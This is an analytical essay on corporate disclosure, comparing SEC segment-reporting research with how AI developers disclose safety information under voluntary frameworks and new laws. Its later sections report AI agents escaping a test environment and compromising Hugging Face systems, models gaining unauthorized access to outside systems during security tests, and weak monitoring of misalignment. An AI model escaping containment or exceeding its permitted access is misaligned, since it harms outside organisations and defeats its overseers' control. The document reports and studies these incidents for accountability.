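Since 2019, companies have been able to redact contracts without asking the SEC first. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022), in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, found that companies redacted more often after this change. Insiders also traded more after their companies filed redacted contracts than after unredacted ones, and this difference grew once the SEC relaxed its oversight. This pattern is hard to explain if the hidden information didn't matter to investors. Bao, Gong and Su found that insiders who sold shares after redacted filings made larger profits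 over the next six months, particularly if the company had private bad news or trade secrets.

Companies may also withhold information to protect somebody else's secrets. In *Do firms follow the SEC's confidential treatment protocols?*, Saavedra (2023) examined loan agreements that limited the borrower's capital spending. Almost 73% left out information, usually by putting the lender's fees in a separate letter that nobody filed. The evidence suggested that lenders wanted to stop their other customers from seeing the terms. But borrowers that seemed short of credit were also more likely to leave out the fees, which suggests that some were hiding bad news of their own.

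### A test for regulators

These studies don't support a general presumption that companies are either honest or dishonest about competitive harm. A regulator has to ask whether the particular item a company wants to withhold is one a rival could profit from or one that would bring scrutiny.

A rival could profit from knowing the dental unit's 45% margin, but shareholders would be pleased to see it. Publishing the bicycle unit's loss would mainly invite scrutiny, because few companies would enter a market after learning that someone else was losing money there. If the company says that publishing the loss would harm it, the regulator can ask which rival would use the figure and how. The company may have a good answer, such as that an established competitor might cut its prices to drive the unit out of the market.

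Many items will reveal both secrets and failure. The other invented company spends $100 million a year on training and research in its Models unit. Shareholders want to know about that spending because the unit is losing $80 million, while rivals would like to know how the company divides the money among its projects. The regulator can separate the total, which mainly exposes management to questions, from the breakdown, which would be more useful to a competitor.

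A regulator that receives the withheld information in confidence can also check the company's record later, much as Bao, Kim and Su did with share prices and profits. The claim of competitive harm is more believable if the company has withheld good and bad results at similar rates. If almost everything it withheld turned out to be bad news, the regulator should be suspicious of its next claim.

The regulator can only ask these questions about items it knows are missing. Fewer than 1% of the loan agreements in Saavedra's sample showed that the borrower had asked the SEC for permission to withhold anything. Segment reports have similar gaps. According to *Hidden Figures*, a 2025 study, about half the time companies with several segments leave out important line items that SFAS 131 requires. The standard requires many of these items only if management uses them internally, so some of the omissions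 may be legal, but a reader of the annual report can't tell which.

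## What changed when finer segment reporting became compulsory?

SFAS 131 led many companies to disclose businesses they had not previously reported separately, although it left them free to organise themselves as they liked. Berger and Hann compared companies' original and restated reports, excluding companies whose restated figures also reflected a merger, a sale or some other accounting change. Of the 2,999 that remained, 22% had reported more than one segment under the old standard, and 40% did so under the new one. Almost a quarter of the companies that had claimed a single line of business now reported several, and none went from several to one.

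Of the 691 companies that added segments, at most 37 could have done so because a business had grown past the size thresholds for separate reporting. The others already had businesses above those thresholds but had not reported them separately.

### Forecasts, share prices and transfers

Segment figures should help forecasters because industries grow at different rates. Suppose that next year sales of garden tools will grow by 2%, sales of bicycles will stay flat and sales of dental equipment will grow by 20%. A reader who thinks the invented company is a garden tool maker will forecast revenue of $1,020 million and, at the overall margin of 10%, a profit of $102 million. A reader who can see all three units will forecast revenue of $1,050 million and a profit of about $119 million.

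Berger and Hann made similar mechanical forecasts for real companies, using the old segments and then the new ones. The new segments gave better forecasts of revenue but slightly worse forecasts of profit. One likely reason is that companies measure segment profit in different ways.

Professional analysts' earnings forecasts became more accurate for companies whose segments changed. The average error fell from 2.41% of the share price to 1.94%, or from about $1.21 to 97 cents on a $50 share. For companies whose segments stayed the same, the error rose from 2.98% to 3.26%, so the improvement wasn't simply because earnings were easier to forecast that year. Analysts' revenue forecasts did not improve significantly. They may already have known most of the revenue figures, since their earlier forecasts partly reflected segment data that companies had not yet published.

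Investors had missed more of the bad news than the good. The study estimated the returns of a hypothetical trader who knew the restated figures a year early, bought shares in companies whose prospects looked better under the new segments and bet against those whose prospects looked worse. Over 12 months, the trader would have beaten comparable shares by 14%, almost entirely by betting against companies. This fits the view that some managers had used SFAS 14 to hide poor results.

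Share prices also fell relative to what the newly revealed businesses would have been worth on their own. Investors usually value a diversified company at less than the sum of its parts. Companies that had always reported several segments traded at a discount of about 16%. Those that had claimed to have only one traded at a discount of 7% before the change and 20% afterwards. The earlier discount suggests that investors had partly guessed that these companies were diversified. Berger and Hann think the new reports probably exposed poor management, but they accept that the reports could also have lowered the companies' value by helping their rivals.

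The last gain was in how managers moved money between units. If the bicycle unit spends more on equipment than it earns, the other units have to cover the difference. SFAS 131 revealed many such transfers. For each extra dollar of transfers that the restated report revealed, a company cut its transfers by about 53 cents over the following year. Some of this decline might have happened anyway, because a company with unusually large transfers in one year will often have smaller ones in the next. Managers may also have reallocated costs so that the transfers only looked smaller.

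The cuts came during the year before each company's first report under SFAS 131. If they were real, managers changed their behaviour because they knew shareholders would soon see the figures. A law on AI reporting could also change companies' behaviour before their first reports, and someone who studied only the published reports would miss it.

### Companies that already reported several segments

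The number of segments is a poor measure of progress for large companies that had never claimed to be a single business. *The Effect of SFAS No. 131 on the Cross-Segment Variability of Profits* (Ettredge, Kwon and colleagues, 2006) examines the gap between the most and least profitable segments at each of more than 1,000 such companies. In the invented company, dental equipment earns 45% and bicycles lose 10%, a gap of 55 percentage points. Merging them into "health and leisure" leaves a gap of only 4 points between the company's two remaining segments.

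The average gap widened after SFAS 131, even among companies that had reported six or more segments. These companies now reported fewer segments on average, so someone who only counted segments would have concluded that they had become more secretive.

The wider gaps in reported margins might not have reflected real differences in profitability, because the new standard also let companies choose their own profit measures. The researchers therefore used the profits of single-business companies in the same industries to estimate how much margins should differ between each company's segments. The reported gaps followed these estimates more closely after the change, so at least some of the new variation was probably real.

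SFAS 131 made companies in general more open, but those with the most to protect still revealed less than the rest. Companies with unusually high profits, or in industries dominated by a few firms, had reported narrower gaps than others under SFAS 14. They continued to do so under SFAS 131, and the relationship was about as strong as before.

Companies that were about to raise money from investors reported wider gaps, and this link became stronger under SFAS 131. These companies had a reason to use the new rules well, because investors who understand a company may charge it less for capital.

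### What happened where the duty became looser

SFAS 131 also dropped SFAS 14's requirement that multinationals report their earnings by region, except for companies that defined their segments geographically. Three former members of the FASB or its Canadian counterpart told Hope and Thomas (2007), in *Managerial Empire Building and Firm Disclosure*, that this was a concession to companies, which had complained about having to report more on their lines of business.

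About 74% of the 502 multinationals in the study stopped reporting earnings by region. They still had to publish their total foreign earnings, so shareholders could see weak foreign profits but not whether a new venture in one country had caused them. Hope and Thomas suspected managers would use this lack of detail for empire building, which means expanding a company for the sake of their own pay, status or job security.

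| Measure | Companies that kept reporting earnings by region | Companies that stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in foreign sales over five years | 13.9% | 29.2% |
| Foreign profit margin in the first year | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Foreign profit margin in the fifth year | 9.1% | 6.4% |
| Market value relative to assets, before the change | 2.15 | 2.05 |
| Market value relative to assets, five years later | 1.87 | 1.57 |

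The companies that stopped reporting expanded abroad about twice as fast as those that continued, with weaker results. Their domestic businesses did not follow this pattern, and the two groups' foreign businesses had grown at similar rates before the change. This makes it unlikely that the companies that stopped were simply worse managed or more ambitious everywhere.

It is harder to rule out that the expansion came first. A manager who already planned a doubtful venture abroad had a good reason to stop reporting by region. Hope and Thomas found no sign that investors or analysts had expected these companies to do worse, but outsiders may not have known of the plans. Even if the lack of regional reporting did not cause the bad investments, it made them harder for shareholders to question.

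### What companies still left out

*Hidden Figures* also gives omission rates for individual segment items, most of which a company must report only if the CODM receives them. The rates cover multi-segment companies from 2000 to 2020. They exclude items that the company as a whole did not report and items that its other segments almost fully accounted for.

| Required item | How often companies left it out |
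|---|---|
| Any measure of profit | 9.4% |
| Total assets | 20.5% |
| Depreciation | 22.4% |
| Capital spending | 30.7% |
| Special items, such as one-off charges | 57.2% |
| Income tax | 87% |

The study's overall omission rate of about half probably overstates how much companies left out. The study counts six alternative measures of profit as six required items, although a company has to publish only one. If they count as one item, a simple average of the study's omission rates is a little under 40%. Many of the remaining omissions are probably innocent, since companies often manage tax and borrowing centrally and have no reason to calculate them for each segment. But companies also left out what a segment spends on buildings and equipment almost a third of the time, and it is harder to believe that the people who allocate a company's money never see that figure.

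To test whether investors needed the missing figures, the researchers matched each company with a portfolio of single-business companies from the same industries. If investors could do without the figures, news about an industry should move both prices at the same time. Among the quarter of companies that disclosed the fewest items, share prices lagged behind the matching portfolios. An investor who bought the companies in this group whose portfolios had just done best, and bet against those whose portfolios had just done worst, would have earned about 1.08% a month. Among the quarter that disclosed the most, the same strategy earned 0.13% a month, which could easily be chance.

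The researchers found no significant delay linked to omissions among companies with very able managers, attentive boards, a broad base of institutional shareholders or few secrets to protect. They conclude that the management approach works when companies apply it properly. But each of these groups contained only about a tenth of the sample, so the study could have missed a moderate delay.

Even if every company complied fully, investors and managers would still want different measures of segment profit. Durney, Gee and Wiebe (2025), in *Segment Profit/Loss and the Limitations of a “Management Approach”*, surveyed professional investors and found that they mainly use segment profit to estimate what a company is worth, so they want a measure based on income and costs that are likely to recur. Managers want one that reflects what the head of the segment can control. For example, the head of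 the bicycle unit can decide to close a factory but not how much the parent company borrows. A measure designed to judge her performance would therefore include the one-off closure cost and leave out interest, which recurs every year.

Durney and colleagues compared the segment profits that companies reported between 2003 and 2018 with the adjusted profits that the same companies presented to investors outside the accounting rules. The official segment profits predicted future performance less well. Segment reporting does show investors how management views the segment, as the FASB intended, but investors are trying to work out how the segment will perform.

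### The 2023 amendment

In 2023, the FASB tried to fill one of these gaps with a rule on significant segment expenses, in Accounting Standards Update (ASU) 2023-07. Companies had rarely disclosed these expenses voluntarily. *Hidden Figures* reports that they left out the cost of goods sold 71.5% of the time, research and development 77.9%, and selling and administrative costs 87.3%.

The amendment also states explicitly that a company with only one reportable segment must make all the same disclosures as a company with several. This will add little for many single-segment companies, because the segment's profit is the company's profit and the main expenses already appear in the consolidated accounts. It will add more if the CODM receives a finer breakdown of costs than the public does. The requirement also gives companies less to gain from claiming to be a single business.

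Most companies first applied the amendment in their annual reports for 2024. The earlier omission rates provide a baseline for judging its effect. If companies still leave out most of these expenses, either their top managers run segments without looking at costs or the companies have avoided the rule in the ways Botosan feared. A large fall in omissions would suggest that companies had been withholding figures their managers already used.

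### How the SEC checks segment reports

The SEC enforces the segment rules mainly through comment letters. EY's *Highlights of trends in 2025 SEC staff comment letters* (2025) explains that SEC staff must review every public company's filings at least once every three years. If they have questions, they send the company a letter and usually ask for a written reply within ten business days, though they often grant more time. They later publish the letters and replies, but a company can ask to keep parts of its reply confidential.

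In the year to June 2025, segment reporting was the third most common subject of these letters to companies worth at least $75 million, behind management's discussion of results and unofficial profit measures. The number of letters fell that year, but EY expected the staff to concentrate on segments as companies adopted the 2023 amendment. The staff settled their concerns on each of the main subjects with an average of only 1.2 letters per company. Many cases end once the company explains its reasoning, sometimes with no change to its report.

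In 2017, the staff asked Alphabet, Google's parent company, what financial data its leaders saw. Alphabet reported only five items for each of its two segments, Google and "Other Bets", and gave no segment assets. It replied that its CODM was Larry Page, then the chief executive, who received weekly summaries of revenue and operating profitability. Sundar Pichai, who ran Google, had more detailed figures, but he was not the CODM, so Alphabet did not have to publish them. According to *Hidden Figures*, Volcano, a smaller company, disclosed only revenue for its segments and said it used no other financial measure to assess them.

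These answers may well have been true. The letters still have some value, because a company must explain itself in writing, and lying to the SEC is far more dangerous than leaving a line out of a table. The staff use the same method for research spending, often asking companies to break it down by project or, if they say they don't track costs that way, to disclose this and explain why. Investors then at least learn that management doesn't have the figure, or says it doesn't.

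The SEC can also bring charges, as it did against PACCAR. PACCAR had reported a pre-tax profit of $68 million for its truck segment in 2009. According to the SEC, the segment combined a parts business that had earned $542 million with truck sales that had lost $474 million. PACCAR paid $225,000 to settle this and other accounting charges. A fine that small would hardly deter a large company from hiding a $474 million loss, although the publicity and legal costs might.

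### Side effects

The best evidence that finer reporting also caused competitive harm is Zhou's finding that companies became less profitable after they had to change their segments. Investors seem to have expected some harm from the start. Ettredge and colleagues cite their earlier study, which found that the shares of the most exposed companies fell on days when the FASB released news about the coming standard.

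Segment managers may also change how they run a business to improve its published figures. Suppose the head of the Cloud unit expects its margin to fall just below a rival's. She could postpone maintenance until January or cancel a training programme, which would raise the reported margin but slightly harm the business. Head office could also raise the reported margin by moving some of Cloud's costs to another segment. Managers who are judged by segment profit have an incentive to improve the figures even when they aren't published, but publication gives top management an incentive too.

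Publication could also discourage some manipulation. Gross, Wagenhofer and Windisch (2024), in *Internal Performance Measures and Earnings Management*, argue that manipulating its public accounts does a company more harm if it calculates segment profits in nearly the same way, because the manipulation also distorts the segment figures. If a company delays recording a loss at the bicycle unit, for instance, its own managers may overestimate how well the unit is doing. A company can avoid this by keeping its internal measures separate from its public accounts, but its segment report then becomes harder to compare with the accounts or with other companies' reports.

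### How much came from the rule and how much from the SEC

Companies reported more segments mainly because of the wording of SFAS 131. The increase appeared in their first reports under the new standard, before the SEC could have questioned many of them. The SEC had also been able to enforce the previous standard, SFAS 14, yet many companies had still claimed to be in one industry. Fear of the SEC probably contributed, since advisers such as Bunce warned companies that it would check. Comparing reports from before and after the change can't separate the effect of that fear from the effect of the wording.

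Earnings by region are the clearest example of disclosure depending on the wording of the rule. Nearly three quarters of the multinationals stopped publishing them once the requirement had gone, although shareholders could still have used them. The companies had been collecting the figures for years, so the cost of preparing them can't have been the main reason they stopped.

Clearer wording may improve disclosure even when the duty hardly changes. In 2009 the FASB reorganised its rules into a single code. *Hidden Figures* reports that the average share of required segment items that companies disclosed rose from 44.5% before to 54% afterwards. Companies with more secrets to protect were especially likely to add required items, perhaps because they had been relying on ambiguities in the old text. SEC comments on segment reporting fell by more than half, which could mean that companies complied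 better or that the SEC paid less attention.

Better wording can't explain the whole increase, because companies also began to disclose more items that were entirely voluntary. The new code had the opposite effect on one required item, segment assets. Disclosure of these fell by about 5% after the code explicitly allowed companies to omit them if they said so and gave the reason.

Any gain from the SEC's policing is much harder to measure. Its letters get companies to explain themselves and sometimes to revise their reports, but a better report after a letter doesn't show what the company would have done without one. Policing matters most for items that a company must disclose only if its chief operating decision maker (CODM) sees them, such as capital spending, because outsiders can't check what the CODM sees. The SEC can ask, but it must rely largely on the company's answer unless it opens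 an investigation and obtains the internal reports.

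## What did AI developers disclose when they could choose?

AI developers published their first safety frameworks and system cards with no regulator like the SEC to question them. Since SB 53 took effect, they have also published some information that the law doesn't require. If the theory is right, we would expect them to have withheld information that would help a rival or invite criticism, and to have seldom volunteered bad news.

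### The Transparency Index

Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked voluntary disclosure by developers of foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models on which companies build other products. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each developer on 100 indicators, awarding one point for each item it adequately discloses, such as how much computing power it used to train its flagship model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of all three editions.

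| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' own search for six |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the researchers asking each company to submit a report, instead of searching public documents as they had in 2023. In response, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If companies had stayed silent mainly for fear of rivals, a request from academics should not have changed much. Some companies had nothing to disclose. Several explained, for instance, that they did not use human labour to create training data. In the models of disclosure, readers can't distinguish such companies from those that are hiding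 something, but here they could once the researchers asked directly.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several others stricter, and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, which got 14 points each. The new companies don't account for the whole fall, because Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI also lost points, 15.5 on average. The tougher indicators may account for much of that loss. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

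A company's transparency score also depends on the effort it puts into reporting. In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), companies that wrote their own reports that year scored considerably higher than the rest. The researchers had to compile reports for six companies, including Anthropic.

Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the models' economic effects. They disclosed more about tests of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its test material overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

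Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which can ask hard questions before they buy. This fits the theory that companies disclose more when readers can penalize them for withholding information. But these three companies don't train the most capable models, so they probably also have fewer secrets that a leading developer would want.

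The Index is only partly about risk. Its indicators range from energy use to the instructions that companies give data workers, so a company could score fairly well and still disclose little about catastrophic risks.

### Late, missing and thin system cards

Three leading developers released models in 2025 without the usual system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental, although paying subscribers could already use the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April, and a spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that it would not get a system card because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later.

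Google and OpenAI each defended releasing a model without a card by saying that it wasn't a major release, not by arguing that major releases don't need cards. Companies had similarly relied on how they defined "industry" under SFAS 14. OpenAI's reason may have been sound, since it already had more capable reasoning models, but OpenAI itself decided what counted as a frontier model.

Grok 4 is a better test of the theory. Within about a week of its release, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Readers then knew that xAI had results, so its silence should have looked like bad news and pressured the company to publish them, but it still waited more than a month.

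Published cards also vary widely in detail. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can download and run. Almost all had a card, and about three quarters had fields devoted to safety. Many of these gave only a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing how anyone had tested it.

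The number of safety-related terms in a model card depended mostly on who had developed the model and had almost no relation to the number of downloads. Users therefore probably don't penalize developers for thin cards, since developers of popular models would otherwise have had the most to gain from writing fuller ones. But a count of terms is a crude measure of quality, and many of these models are far less capable than the ones that worry regulators. Safety frameworks are no more uniform than model cards.

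### What METR saw and the public did not

An outsider needs to see more than the public does to judge what a developer left out. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about them, has had access to nonpublic information from Anthropic several times.

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page report on its models. It did so under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment that it could rewrite. Parts of the report may also help Anthropic meet its duties under SB 53, but the law doesn't require a public report on this scale. Anthropic also has a separate "frontier compliance framework". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that this framework is weaker and contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,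 defended it as necessary for flexibility.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based on Anthropic's internal version of the report and covers its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The three METR researchers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

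An outsider compared two versions of the same report, which is the nearest thing in AI to the restated segment reports that companies published under SFAS 131. Part of what the public version lacked was bad news. Anthropic's motive is unclear, because an example of misconduct that monitoring handled badly might show an attacker how to repeat the misconduct. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and a company that cared only about hiding failure might well have used that right, but Anthropic did not. Jurkovic and colleagues read only the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

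METR has since had much closer access. According to a Japanese news article (Akinai, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that it could redact confidential information from their risk analysis but not veto publication.

On 5 November METR published two assessments of automated research, in which AI models speed up the development of their successors. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it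 was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR was allowed to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But evidence of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is useful to rivals and critics for the same reason. Even if Anthropic's competitive reason were honest, the redactions would still make it harder for outsiders to argue that the company had crossed its own threshold.

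METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in May about Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but partly because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative.

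### Who could use the missing information?

The accounting studies suggest asking who would use a withheld item and how. For AI, possible users include attackers as well as rivals and overseers. The table gives a rough judgement for each kind of information.

| Information | Value to rivals | Value to overseers and critics | Likelier motive for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | High | High, especially to copyright holders | Either |
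| Total training compute | Fairly low | High, because some laws use it as a threshold | Avoiding scrutiny |
| Compute for each project | High | Moderate | Protection from rivals |
| How safeguards work | Moderate | High | Security |
| How often safeguards fail | Low | High | Avoiding scrutiny |
| Dangerous-capability scores | Low after release | High | Avoiding scrutiny |
| Internal deployment | High | High | Either |

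It can be hard to tell why a developer keeps its training data sources secret. A list of sources could help a rival copy a good selection, but it could also help someone sue. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such lawsuit, so legal risk may be an even stronger reason for secrecy than competition.

Disclosing safeguards may benefit the public as well as rivals. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Researchers at AI companies have told her that they read other companies' system cards and risk reports for ideas on monitoring and alignment training, though these documents rarely contain enough detail to be very useful. Cotra works with METR, which has an interest in more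 outside investigation, but her point also counts against Anthropic, the company she might be expected to favour. If rivals can't copy Anthropic's monitoring, they may run equally dangerous models with worse monitoring.

Revealing dangerous-capability scores should harm a developer less than revealing most other information, since the scores don't tell a rival how to build the model. The main risk to the developer is that people might demand more regulation, and a developer that withholds scores for that reason is trying to avoid scrutiny.

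Disclosing a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities is riskier before a model's release than after. Rivals would learn that an ability is within reach, which could help them decide where to spend their money, and they may infer that a launch is coming. The developer might also fear bad publicity, or a government that takes control of its research for reasons unrelated to safety. Attackers could use the scores to decide which model to steal or misuse. After release, rivals and attackers can test the model themselves, so they learn much less from the score. Details of how the testers got the model to perform a dangerous task remain sensitive for longer.

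### Bad news that developers chose to publish

The simple models of disclosure explain the summer of 2026 poorly. In July, agents based on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), which draws partly on OpenAI's own account, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned some 481 million transcripts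 and found nothing else as serious.

The theory can explain part of this. A company with bad news gains less from silence if somebody else may reveal it. Hugging Face could have reported the attack on its own systems, and METR was about to receive Anthropic's transcripts. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published its own account of tests in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. That bad news was already public when Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October.

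Other admissions are harder to explain this way. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, points out that Anthropic's report disclosed an eleven-month gap, which the company had not noticed earlier, in the classifiers that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists further admissions, including that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour and had let unmonitored agents reach sensitive resources. Apparently, nobody outside the company was about to reveal any of this.

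One explanation for voluntary disclosure is reputation. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it raises the standard for others by showing that a company can develop AI responsibly. He points to several decisions that cost the company money. Mowshowitz agrees that they did but thinks other considerations forced some of them. Anthropic also supported SB 53, and evidence of danger from its own models helps the case for regulation.

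Once a company has promised regular reports and invited a reviewer, a missing report or review would also raise questions. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's policy, and they released an independent review by METR with it. As in the cheap-talk model, a trusted reviewer can benefit the developer too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), although no law required it.

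A company can publish the facts of an incident and still present them favourably. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' intrusions were best explained by a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, since the test environment had an internet connection it should not have had. It later retreated from the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. The theory predicts this kind of difference between what a company tells lawmakers and what it tells researchers.

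These cases also show that developers can be unaware of their own bad news. The January incident was in Anthropic's records for about seven months before anyone at the company identified it. Anthropic was not concealing the incident during that time, but a company that searches its records less thoroughly will have fewer incidents to disclose.

Most of the voluntary admissions here come from one company, and nobody knows what share of the bad news they represent. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that the record of incidents is "selected by disclosure". Outsiders couldn't tell a developer that published ten of its twelve bad findings from one that published ten of a hundred.

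### How the predictions fared

| Prediction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers withhold more when rivals would learn more | Supported | They reveal little about training data, and Anthropic redacted evidence about faster research. Secrecy about total compute fits less well. |
| "Low risk" covers a wide range of models | Supported, by one developer's reports | The label covered models that may have crossed a warning threshold. |
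| Developers are more reassuring when they address government | Supported, by one case | Anthropic's letter to Congress played down the incidents. |
| Developers reveal bad news only when someone else is about to | Contradicted | Anthropic disclosed the classifier gap and several training failures. |
| Good results get figures and weak ones get adjectives | Contradicted in Anthropic's incident reports | Anthropic gave exact numbers of incidents and described the search that had missed one. |
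| Reports are vaguest near a costly threshold | Untestable so far | Anthropic's redactions came near a threshold, but fear of rivals explains them equally well. |
| Worrying results bring more detail than reassuring ones | Untestable so far | There are too few comparable reports. |
| Developers release old results after an outsider reports a problem | Untestable | Outsiders rarely know when a developer first saw a result. |
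| Middling results stay hidden along with bad ones | Untestable | Outsiders don't see the unpublished results. |
| Bad results disappear most often from tests that a developer could have skipped | Untestable | Developers don't publish complete lists of the tests they ran. |

Accounting researchers could study restated reports from thousands of companies, whereas the comparisons for AI come from a few reviews by METR, mostly of Anthropic. Developers that let outsiders read their internal reports may well have less to hide than those that refuse, so these reviews could make the industry look more open than it is.

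## What must AI developers now report, and where can they still choose?

Publishing a safety framework or reporting on a new model is no longer entirely voluntary for large AI developers. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that make some of this reporting compulsory, but as of December 2026 only the Californian and European laws are in force. All four laws leave developers much of the freedom that companies have under ASC 280, the US segment reporting rules, and in some areas they leave more.

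### The four laws

The state laws share most of their wording. In AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025), a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers bear most of the duties. Smaller ones must publish a few basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller one could break these rules without risking a fine under the act.

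| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Starts on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| What large developers publish | A framework, and a report on each new or substantially modified model | The same | The same, plus the results of a yearly audit | A summary of training content |
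| What they send to authorities | Summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports | The same, plus a statement of ownership | The same as New York | Technical documents on request, and incident reports |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

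All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended version of March 2026 closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules.

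The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Neither of the other states requires one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Lawyers disagree about when developers must start reporting on new models in Illinois. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, gives January 2028, while the law firm Wilson Sonsini says most provisions take effect a year earlier. The act gives no separate date for these reports, which suggests January 2027. But in them, large developers have to summarise the risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, and Illinois won't require a framework until 2028.

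The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it trained on, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

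Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The European Commission explains that the Code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while its safety and security chapter is for the few with the most advanced models. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each model, but must publish summaries of them only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that signatories must give the AI Office their technical documentation when it asks, but are only recommended to publish it. The public may therefore learn less from the European rules than from the Californian ones, even though the European regulator can learn more.

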